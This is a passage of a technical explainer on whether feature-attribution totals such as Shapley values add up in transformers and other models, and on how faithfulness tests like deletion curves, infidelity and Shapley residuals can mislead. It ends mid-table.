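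The proof assumes that the model has no positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in a real transformer. It also requires the additive model to hold for texts of different lengths. At a fixed length n, a transformer can be additive, because equal weights of 1/n make the average a sum divided by a constant. The theorem therefore applies when tokens are deleted, but not when they are replaced with a neutral placeholder, which leaves the length unchanged.

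Another gap is that BERT, like many models, puts a special token at the start of every text, which can reveal the text's length. If all weights are equal and the text has n other tokens, the special token gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), and a later layer could recover the sum by dividing the average by that weight. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size can't undo the averaging because there are far too many possible texts to memorise, but division doesn't require memorising them. For real models, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

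Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words, each with a fixed weight, and drew each text's label with log-odds equal to the sum of its words' weights. They trained three small transformers (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2), all with positional embeddings, on these texts. An ordinary fully connected network learned the sum fairly well, but the transformers gave almost the same output no matter how often the word "perfect" appeared.

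In one of their examples, a four-layer BERT outputs 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and −2.5 for "worst worst". To match these outputs, an additive model has to give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT outputs 0.0, about halfway between its outputs for the two words alone.

### A value and an importance for each token

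Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), gives each token two numbers. The value v is the output when the token appears alone, and the importance s determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

F = Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(sᵢ), summing over all tokens in the text

Suppose two tokens have values +2 and −1, and weights before normalisation, exp(s), of 1 and 3 respectively. Their weighted average is (1 × 2 + 3 × (−1)) / 4 = −0.25. The Shapley totals in the last column use 0 as the value of an empty text.

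| Tokens present | SLALOM | Adding the values | Adding Shapley totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 2 | 2 | 1.375 |
| second only | −1 | −1 | −1.625 |
| both | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

Adding the values gives +1 for the whole text, which has the wrong sign. The Shapley totals are correct for the whole text but underestimate the 2.25 increase in output from deleting the second token.

In SLALOM, deleting token i lowers the output by

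αᵢ (vᵢ − F) / (1 − αᵢ)

where αᵢ is the token's share of the total weight. The sign depends on whether the token's value is above or below the score of the whole text. Deleting a mildly positive word with a value of 1 lowers the score of a lukewarm review but raises the score of an enthusiastic one. A single number for that word can't be right in both.

Running the model on each token alone gives that token's value, and running it on pairs gives the weights. In the example, −0.25 is a quarter of the way from −1 to 2, so the first token has a quarter of the weight. For n different tokens, this takes 2n − 1 runs. This method is numerically unstable, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to thousands of altered texts.

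SLALOM described the transformers trained on the ten-word texts better than a linear model did, but the advantage was smaller for a one-layer GPT-2 than for a two-layer BERT. For BERT, the mean squared error was 0.10 with SLALOM and 0.28 with a linear model. For GPT-2, the errors were 0.17 and 0.20.

They then tested removal faithfulness on models trained on real reviews, by deleting up to ten random tokens and using each explanation to predict the change in the output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 percent lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that samples subsets, did about as well as layer-wise relevance propagation. Some of SLALOM's advantage may come from its training texts, because this version learns from reviews with up to five tokens missing,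 while SHAP's weighting also favors accuracy on nearly empty texts.

SLALOM and SHAP both scored 0.032 on a deletion test, where lower is better, and LIME scored 0.094. The test depends only on how an explanation ranks the tokens, so Leemann and colleagues combine SLALOM's v and s into one score per token, v × exp(s). They derive this score from the slope of the output, but the slope is proportional to (v − F) × exp(s). Their formula would give the mildly positive word a positive score even in the enthusiastic review.

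SLALOM also can't represent negation. A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values, so if "not" and "bad" are both negative alone, "not bad" has to be negative too. Sparse interaction methods such as SPEX can give the pair its own term.

### SHAP values for internal features

Addition has a firmer basis inside a transformer, because each attention head and each layer of neurons adds its output to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. The logits are nearly a linear function of the final sum. A sparse autoencoder divides the residual stream further by approximating the vector at one layer as a sum of features, each multiplied by its activation. Features are directions that people can often interpret as concepts.

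Two papers from October 2026 examine totals for such features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* uses GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. Its experiment had three steps:

1. Train two probes, small classifiers that read the features and predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive.
2. Compute each feature's SHAP value in the probe, averaged over 2,000 sentences.
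3. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measure how far the model's own logits shift between "wonderful" and "awful".

The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects for 116 features. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Score for each feature | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
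| Weight in the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, non-linear probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |

SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better than this, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 in the non-linear probe. So agreement between methods is poor evidence that they correctly identify what determines the model's output.

These weak correlations are little evidence for or against additivity. For a linear probe, SHAP values are exact removal effects, so interactions in the probe can't explain the weak correlations. But the SHAP values describe the probe, while the intervention measures effects on GPT-2, and a probe may rely on a feature that has no influence on GPT-2's next word.

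The average SHAP values probably failed to predict direction for an even simpler reason. In the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean in the evaluation sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance, whereas the weight alone did predict direction.

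The paper also tests SHAP on sentences edited in a known way. SHAP's AUROC for identifying the features whose activation had changed was 0.792 after a clause expressing sentiment was added, but 0.520, close to chance, after a sentiment word was deleted. The paper suggests this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that the scores describe the edited sentence, where the deleted word's own features may no longer be active.

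### Do feature effects add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested additivity directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They studied three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or completing a fact. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position, removed random subsets of them while leaving everything else in the vector unchanged, and recorded the output. They then fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others.

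At the fixed, fairly late layers they chose, the additive model left 1.5 to 8.2 percent of the variation in the typical prompt unexplained, depending on the language model and task. Its ranking of the subsets correlated with the true ranking at 0.978 on average, and adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.996.

The errors were more noticeable in predicting whether removing a subset would raise or lower the output. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and task, the additive model predicted the wrong direction 9 percent of the time, and the model with pairs 5 percent. As with the product of 20 features, a low average error can hide larger errors when only one feature is missing.

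Additivity also depends on the layer. The effects would add exactly if the rest of the network were linear, but more non-linear computation follows an earlier layer. On three of the tasks, the unexplained share was 11 to 28 percent at the earliest layers tested. It was lower at the latest layers in eight of nine comparisons and rose from 20 to 26 percent in the ninth, Llama on a copying task.

The unexplained share also depends on the choice of features. Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 features into 16 other directions that span the same space and have the same sum. The unexplained share was lower for the original features than for the mixtures in all 18 combinations. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, it was 2 percent for the original features and 12 percent for the mixtures. So the autoencoder's features are better units for addition than arbitrary directions.

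The additive model fit much worse for steering, which means adding features to change a language model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published features to Llama, each at a different layer, and measured its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model explained only about 36 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the model with pairwise interactions explained about 61 percent. Features interact here because a change at one layer passes through later layers where other features are added. Further interactions arise because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

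### When later layers compensate

Removing a whole component can have a surprisingly small effect because later components make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named this behaviour, found that knocking out one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B increased the effect of another. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, but Chinchilla was trained without it.

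Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report figures for a well-studied case in GPT-2 Small. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three attention heads help produce the answer, "Mary". The logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

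Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if one measures only its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method instead measures how much the effect of removing each head increases after the three main heads are removed. This increase is the sum of all the interactions that link that head to the three. It identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model.

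Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which the later component is not dormant at all. It already pushes against the main one, and removal ends that opposition. A small example shows why a single removal can't tell the two apart:

| | Dormant backup | Standing counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Main component adds | 5 | 5 |
| Later component adds | 0 | −2 |
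| Later component adds if the main one is missing | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 5 | 3 |
| Shapley totals | 4 and 1 | 4 and −1 |
| Fall in output when the main one is removed | 3 | 3 |

In both cases, the main component adds 5 to the output and has a Shapley total of 4, and removing it lowers the output by 3. The amounts the components add account for the full output, but the main component's 5 overstates the effect of removing it. The removal effect alone understates how much the component contributes to the intact model.

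Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually to separate the two explanations. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' activations step by step from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each step.

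If a unit is a backup that switches on, its contribution should jump. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 units changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons' contributions. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose units linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the 81 are not a random sample. But in the GPT-2 case with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

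Both mechanisms may exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) compares removing certain attention heads altogether with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. Heads that suppress copying responded to the direct cut, as counterweights should. Backup heads responded only to full removal, which suggests that they react to changes elsewhere in the network.

### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

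Another approach is to make the sums exact by holding part of the model constant. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach at Anthropic. They train a set of features to imitate the model's MLPs, the layers of neurons that process each token position separately. For a given prompt, they then make three adjustments:

- They fix the attention weights at the values the model used for that prompt.
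- They fix the divisors that the model uses to normalise its vectors.
- They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output.

After this, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, which an attribution graph draws as edges. But each feature still switches on only above a threshold, so effects that pass through several features may not add up.

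Contributions calculated with fixed attention weights don't account for how the weights change when a token is deleted. In the example with values +2 and −1, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the contributions are 0.5 and −0.75, which add up to the output of −0.25. If the second token's value drops to zero and the weights stay the same, the output is 0.5, which matches the first token's contribution. But if the second token is deleted, the first gets all the attention and the output is 2. HGNAN, the hypergraph model that stores its weights after training, has the same limitation.

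The error terms also make the output match the original model's, whether or not the features work the way that model does. Without them, the largest set of features for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the graphs by changing features in the original model. The results generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

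Holding attention fixed leaves out why the model attends to one token rather than another, which is sometimes exactly what needs explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with "B". The original graph traces the answer to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't explain why the model chose that letter over "A" or "C".

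Their extension explains the attention scores. Before normalisation, each score is a sum of terms for pairs of features, with one feature at the attending position and the other at the position it attends to. In the multiple-choice prompt, these terms show that the relevant heads give higher scores to positions with a "correct answer" feature. When the researchers reduced that feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

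These pair terms add up exactly to the score, but not to the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find the important competing positions. They also found that other heads compensated for their changes. To change the model's answer in another example, they had to alter 3 to 10 percent of the attention heads, but fewer than half as many when they fixed the other heads' attention.

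*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) still treats attention, normalisation and the MLPs' non-linearities as constants when computing its graphs. The graphs' edges can show how information reached a feature on a given prompt, but they can't predict the effect of a removal that changes where the model attends.

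## How can totals be tested against the model's behaviour?

Ameisen and colleagues checked their attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. Researchers can check any contribution totals in a similar way by removing some parts, running the model, and comparing the change in output with the sum of those parts' totals.

### Why checking the sum is not enough

The model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) has Shapley totals of 1, 1 and 1, because the product's 2 is shared equally. They sum to the prediction of 3, so they pass the completeness check exactly. With only three features, we can also check all eight rows of the removal game, which Kumar and colleagues list:

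| Features present | Model | Shapley totals | Error | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The totals are wrong in four rows. A common summary of such errors is R², the share of the variation in the output that an explanation g accounts for:

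R² = 1 − Σ [v(S) − g(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]²

where v̄ is the average output over the rows tested. Here v̄ is 1 and the denominator is 8. The Shapley totals have squared errors that add up to 4, so their R² is 0.5.

An R² of 0.5 could mean that the method is poor or that no additive explanation can do much better. To find out which, we can fit the best additive explanation to the same rows, with equal weights and a free base value. The totals stay at 1, 1 and 1, but the base value falls to −0.5, which halves the squared error and raises R² to 0.75. So half of the shortfall comes from requiring an exact match in the first and last rows. The other half comes from additivity, and only a term for x₂ and x₃ together can remove it. The best fit is slightly wrong in every row, including the prediction being explained, so it isn't necessarily the better explanation.

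### Which removals to test

With more features, nobody can check every row, so researchers usually mask random sets of features and calculate R² on that sample. This is the most direct test of removal faithfulness, but the result depends on which sets they draw.

Suppose a model adds up 20 features worth 1 each and adds a bonus of 10 if all 20 are present. If each feature has an even chance of being masked, the bonus appears in about one masked input in a million. A test with 10,000 masked inputs has only a 1 percent chance of including it. Compare an explanation that ignores the bonus with the Shapley totals, which share it equally:

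| | Model | Totals of 1 each | Shapley totals of 1.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with all 20 features | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Output with 10 features | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| R² on random half-masked inputs | | 1.00 | −4.25 |
| Fall in output when one feature is removed | 11 | 1 | 1.5 |

A negative R² means the explanation predicts worse than always guessing the average. The totals of 1 get a perfect score because they are right in every row except the one with all 20 features, which is the prediction people want explained. In neither explanation are the totals close to the effect of removing one feature.

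The test should compare drops from the full output, so that an error about the full input counts in every comparison. It should also report the error separately for small and large removals.

### Infidelity and correlation

Infidelity measures the error in predicted changes directly. For an explanation φ and a random change I to the input, Shanklin and colleagues give the formula as

infidelity = E [ ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

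In this formula, φᵢ is an effect per unit of change. If every feature goes from 1 to 0 when it is removed, as in the small model above, φᵢ is the feature's total. Infidelity is then the average squared gap between the sum of the removed features' totals and the actual fall in the model's output, so the best score is zero.

In that model, removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 1, 2 and 2. We can therefore compare the Shapley totals with totals that copy these falls:

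| Removals tested | Infidelity of (1, 1, 1) | Infidelity of (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| each feature alone | 0.67 | 0 |
| all seven possible removals | 0.57 | 1.14 |

Which explanation is better depends on which removals are tested. Totals of (1, 2, 2) exactly match the effect of removing any one input, but they predict that removing x₂ and x₃ together lowers the output by 4, when it actually falls by 2.

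Faithfulness correlation is a less strict test. It draws sets of a fixed size and calculates the correlation between the sum of the totals in each set and the fall in output when that set is removed. Multiplying every total by ten or adding 5 to each doesn't change the score, because all the sets have the same size. So a high correlation does not show that any total has the right size or even the right sign. The score can also change sign when the set size changes. Suppose totals of 1, 2 and 2 have a correlation of 1 with the falls from single removals. The sums for pairs are 3, 3 and 4, and if the corresponding falls are 3, 3 and 2, the correlation is −1.

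### Insertion and deletion curves

The most popular tests use only the ranking of the parts. A deletion test removes the part with the largest total, then the next largest, and so on, and records the output at each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds parts in the same order. The scores are the areas under the two curves, which are roughly the average outputs along the way:

deletion score = average of v(N without the top k parts), over k = 0, 1, …, n

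insertion score = average of v(the top k parts alone), over the same k

A good ranking should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. These tests can show that an explanation has missed an influential part, but two explanations with the same ranking get the same scores, no matter how much their totals differ.

Deletion and insertion tests can conflict even as tests of ranking. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the order x₂, x₁, x₃ has a deletion score of 1, the best possible, because the first two removals eliminate the whole output. Its insertion score is also 1, the worst possible, because the product adds nothing until x₃ is inserted last. The order x₁, x₂, x₃ scores 1.25 on both tests. The Shapley totals are all equal, so their scores depend on how the software breaks ties.

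*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. In the small model the result is zero for every order. More generally, if a game has no interactions above pairs, then for any set S

v(S) − v(N without S) = (sum of Shapley values in S) − (sum of Shapley values outside S)

because each pairwise interaction counts in full when both members are in S, negatively when neither is, and not at all when they are separated. The Shapley ranking therefore gets the best possible combined score no matter how large the pairwise interactions are. It would get that score for fever and cough, where removing either symptom changes the output in the direction opposite to its total.

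Test results also depend on how the output is measured. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records how often the model's answer flips as tokens are removed, instead of how far its probability moves. In a two-way choice, a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 then counts as no change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip. The paper argues that scoring each token by the effect of zeroing it would in theory do best if probability were the measure. That is true without interactions, but it fails in the small model, where the effects of single removals rank x₂ and x₃ above x₁. This order has a deletion score of 1.25, worse than the 1 for x₂, x₁, x₃.

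Ranking features by their totals should at least score better than ranking them at random. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP and MAPLE, another method based on local linear fits, had worse average insertion scores than random rankings. One possible reason is that the test replaced features with random draws from a normal distribution, while SHAP usually computes its totals against a sample of real data. The totals and the test would then use different removal games.

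### Unrealistic inputs

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how much the replacement matters for images. They calculated deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. The replacements included black or average-coloured pixels, random noise and shuffled pieces of the same image. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement.

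In a linear model, the best method depends on how the test changes the features. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. Picard and colleagues prove that methods which report this product, such as Integrated Gradients, are optimal under that test. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so methods that report slopes are optimal instead. Each method correctly measures the effect of a different change, although Picard and colleagues call the results a contradiction. Computing totals with one baseline and testing them with another would be a mistake.

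Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because about 80 percent of the average insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, as measured by distance to the nearest training image in the model's representation. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. An insertion test begins with a blank or noisy image, so methods score well largely by quickly restoring something recognisable. The model also confidently assigned a class to most of the supposedly empty images. If grey pixels are themselves evidence for a class, a test can't separate the effect of removing the original pixels from the effect of adding grey ones.

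The replacements that removed information most effectively also produced the least realistic images. Researchers have proposed several ways around this, each with a drawback:

- A generative model can fill the gap with plausible content. But suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The generator replaces the snow with more snow, the output barely moves, and the test wrongly suggests that the snow didn't matter.
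- Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that produces zero activity just before the classifier's last layer, and use it as the replacement. It gave a better compromise than the other replacements they tried, but it has to be computed for each model, and the search may not find the best image. Nor does an image that is neutral as a whole guarantee that patches of it are neutral inside a photograph.
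- A procedure called ROAR removes the top features and retrains the model, so that the gaps are familiar to it. The results then describe the retrained model. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it intervenes on the model as well as the input.
- *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution* ties the explanation itself to the distribution of the data. Its own deletion and insertion tests still replace features with independent random values, though, so they can produce combinations that never occur.

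Training the original model on masked inputs before explaining it avoids ROAR's drawback, but only people who control the training can do this. Everyone else can at least run the test with two reasonable baselines.

### Keeping or removing the top parts

Some tests examine a single set R of parts that an explanation marks as important. Totals can supply such a set if one keeps the few largest. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only R remains, so low is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when R is removed, so high is good. Shanklin and colleagues construct a game with four features and an output of 20 in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different explanation. R is the two features with the largest totals, and infidelity uses single removals:

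| Totals | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

None of the three explanations sums to 20, so a completeness check would reject them all.

For graphs, R is a subgraph and the usual scores are versions of the same two tests. Let p(G) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen class for the graph G:

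- Fid− = | p(G) − p(R alone) |, where low is good
- Fid+ = | p(G) − p(G without R) |, where high is good

RFid− and RFid+ delete random edges instead of everything at once. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) write these scores and several others as one formula, the average change in output over a distribution of altered graphs. They prove that changing the distribution can move the same explanation's score by as much as the score's whole range. In an experiment with three graph models, changing the distribution also changed the models' ranking, although some differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

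They also found that Fid+ and RFid+ don't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. For example, if a one-layer network predicts something about the first node in a chain, only the edge to the second node can matter. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation, so it gives that edge alone the same score as the entire chain. RFid+ deletes each edge with a fixed probability, so the chance of deleting the relevant edge doesn't depend on how many others the explanation includes.

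Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges. If only one edge matters, deleting one at random hits it half the time when there are two edges and a tenth of the time when there are ten. For one model, enlarging the explanations from the top 30 percent of edges to the top 90 percent raised RFid+ slightly, from 18 to 21, but lowered the corrected score from 54 to 34.

However, Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a graph network responds to every difference within its reach, a perfectly faithful explanation is uninformative because it can't leave out anything the network responds to. A test therefore needs to allow small errors.

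### Explanations that pass without explaining

One can check a faithfulness test by giving it explanations that are known to be wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) did this with self-explaining graph networks in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. In these networks, an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier predicts from that subgraph alone. This seems to guarantee that the explanation contains whatever the prediction depends on.

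But the extractor receives the whole graph, so it can encode the answer in its choice of nodes. In one example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to check which node it received. Its predictions are always correct, even though the explanations never include a red or blue node.

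Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of network to behave this way on four datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy. They then allowed each faithfulness test up to 50 altered versions of each graph and counted how many of these explanations it rejected. The table gives the range over the three networks, in percent:

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | RFid− | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
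|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mutagenic molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Film reviews | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

Edge deletions can't reveal the trick in the first dataset because they don't change the number of red and blue nodes. Fid− doesn't detect it when the explanation is the green node, because blue nodes don't outnumber red ones once everything else is removed, so the extractor selects green again.

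EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is their own proposal. It keeps the explanation R, adds back various parts of the rest of the graph, and takes the largest change in the prediction:

EST(R, G) = max d( prediction for G, prediction for G′ ), over all G′ that contain R and lie inside G

where d measures how far apart two predictions are. Keeping the green node and a few blue ones, for example, changes the prediction. On two datasets EST rejected only about half of the bad explanations, but an auditor who examines many explanations from one network would still notice the problem. EST may also reject a good explanation when a partial graph is so unusual that the model behaves erratically, and it can't detect irrelevant parts inside R.

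Misleading explanations also arose without any manipulation. One network classified digits with 87 percent accuracy, but its explanations mostly highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5 percent of them. No test rejected any explanations from another network, trained on film reviews, because it gave the entire graph as its explanation, which always passes a test of sufficiency.

The equivalent check for contribution totals is to remove random sets of parts whose totals are near zero. If the totals are faithful, the output should hardly change. In the admissions model, gender and department both had totals of zero, but removing either would change the output.

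### Shapley residuals

The tests so far score a whole explanation or a set of parts. Shapley residuals, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, score each feature by how far it is from adding the same amount in every context.

Picture each subset of features as a corner of a cube, with an edge wherever one more feature arrives. For feature i, write the change in output on each edge where i arrives and zero on every other edge. If i always adds the same amount, some game vᵢ has exactly these differences between its corners. Otherwise, find the game that comes closest in the least-squares sense. The residual is what remains:

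rᵢ = (changes due to feature i) − (differences in the closest game vᵢ)

Stern and Tettenhorst developed this decomposition in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017). They showed that the Shapley value of i is vᵢ(N) − vᵢ(∅), and that a game is additive exactly when every feature's changes fit some game perfectly. The residual is thus the information the Shapley value does not capture.

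In the office-occupancy model, a light level of 320 had a Shapley value of −0.04, the average of its contributions without the hour (+0.16) and with it (−0.24). With two features, the cube is a square with four edges, and the residual for light is 0.10 in size on each edge. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.20, half the size of the interaction (−0.40) and five times the size of the Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues calculated residuals for 1,000 readings, and those with a light level around 320 stood out. A user who saw both the Shapley value and the size of the residual would know that −0.04 doesn't mean light hardly matters.

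Residuals also work for groups, because a group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, x₁ has a residual of zero, while x₂ and x₃ have non-zero residuals that cancel, so the total for x₂ and x₃ as a group can be trusted. A group's residual is zero only if no feature in the group interacts with a feature outside it. Kumar and colleagues go slightly too far in stating that it is zero if and only if adding the whole group always has the same effect. In 2x₁x₃(1 − x₂), adding x₁ and x₂ together never changes the output, but their joint residual isn't zero, because each still interacts with x₃.

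The main drawback is that the calculation needs every row of the removal game, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features, or between a million and a billion rows. Residuals also don't show which other feature is involved, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether residuals would help people make better decisions.

### Testing on models with known answers

Another approach is to run explanation methods on models whose structure is known. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) builds models that are sums of separate terms, some of which depend on several features, and compares each method's contributions with the true terms. If a term depends on x₂ and x₃ together, it adds the method's contributions for x₂ and x₃ before comparing.

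On 2,000 synthetic models, SHAP did best, and every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. The next table gives results on four real datasets for neural networks (NN and CNN) and GAMs, which here could include interaction terms. The error is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the contributions are in the right proportions and 1 if they are unrelated to the true ones. PDP is partial dependence, and SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features.

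| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices, NN | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), NN | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO (home loans), GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
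| FICO (home loans), NN | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| MNIST (digits), CNN | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

The comparison probably makes SHAP look more accurate than it is. SHAP measures each contribution from the average, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average of each term back to SHAP's figures before comparing them. This is a fair way to align the definitions, but it corrects SHAP's figures with information from the true model. LIME and MAPLE get no such correction, even though constants can move between the terms of an additive model without changing any prediction. SHAPR did worse than SHAP, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. But SHAPR shouldn't be expected to recover the model's own terms, because conditioning on dependent features moves credit between them even in a perfectly additive model.

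Adding up contributions before comparing them also hides the problem with interactions. The Shapley totals for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ would get a perfect score because x₂ and x₃ together contribute 2, but so would totals of 1, 5 and −3. Failing the test on easy models is a good reason not to trust a method on harder ones, but a method that passes may still mispredict the effect of removing a single feature.

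Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods whose contributions best predicted the model's output gave the most accurate individual contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models. Each correlation is based on only four or five methods, but the low ones are consistent with what the completeness check showed, that predicting the output well is weak evidence that the individual totals are accurate.

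### A test procedure

Which errors matter depends on what people will do with the totals. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant with a short credit history and high use of available credit. Together these two factors raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley totals are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Removing one factor at a time would reveal this error. If either of the interacting factors were enough to add the 4, however, removing just one would change nothing, and the test would have to remove both to find the effect.

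A practical test therefore covers both small and large removals:

1. Decide which removals people will use the totals to predict and how large an error would mislead them. Use the same baseline and output scale for the totals and the test.
2. Check that the totals sum to the prediction minus the base value. If a method that should be complete fails, there is a bug or too much sampling error.
3. Remove each part alone and compare the fall in output with its total. This takes one run per part.
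4. Remove a few hundred larger sets of different sizes, including some that contain only parts with totals near zero. Record the errors separately for each size.
5. Fit the best additive explanation to the falls in half of these sets, and test it on the other half. This shows how much of the error any additive method would have.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with totals computed from a second reasonable baseline.

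For x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the falls measured in step 3 are 1, 2 and 2, but the totals predict 1, 1 and 1. The best additive fit to all seven falls gives each feature 1.25, which is still 0.75 too low for x₂ and x₃, so another additive method won't solve the problem. To find what would, one can test pairs of features for interactions, both in the full input and against the baseline, as Archipelago does. Here only x₂ and x₃ interact. A group total for the two is exact if people will only change them together, but a pair term is necessary if people may change just one.

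| Result | What to use |
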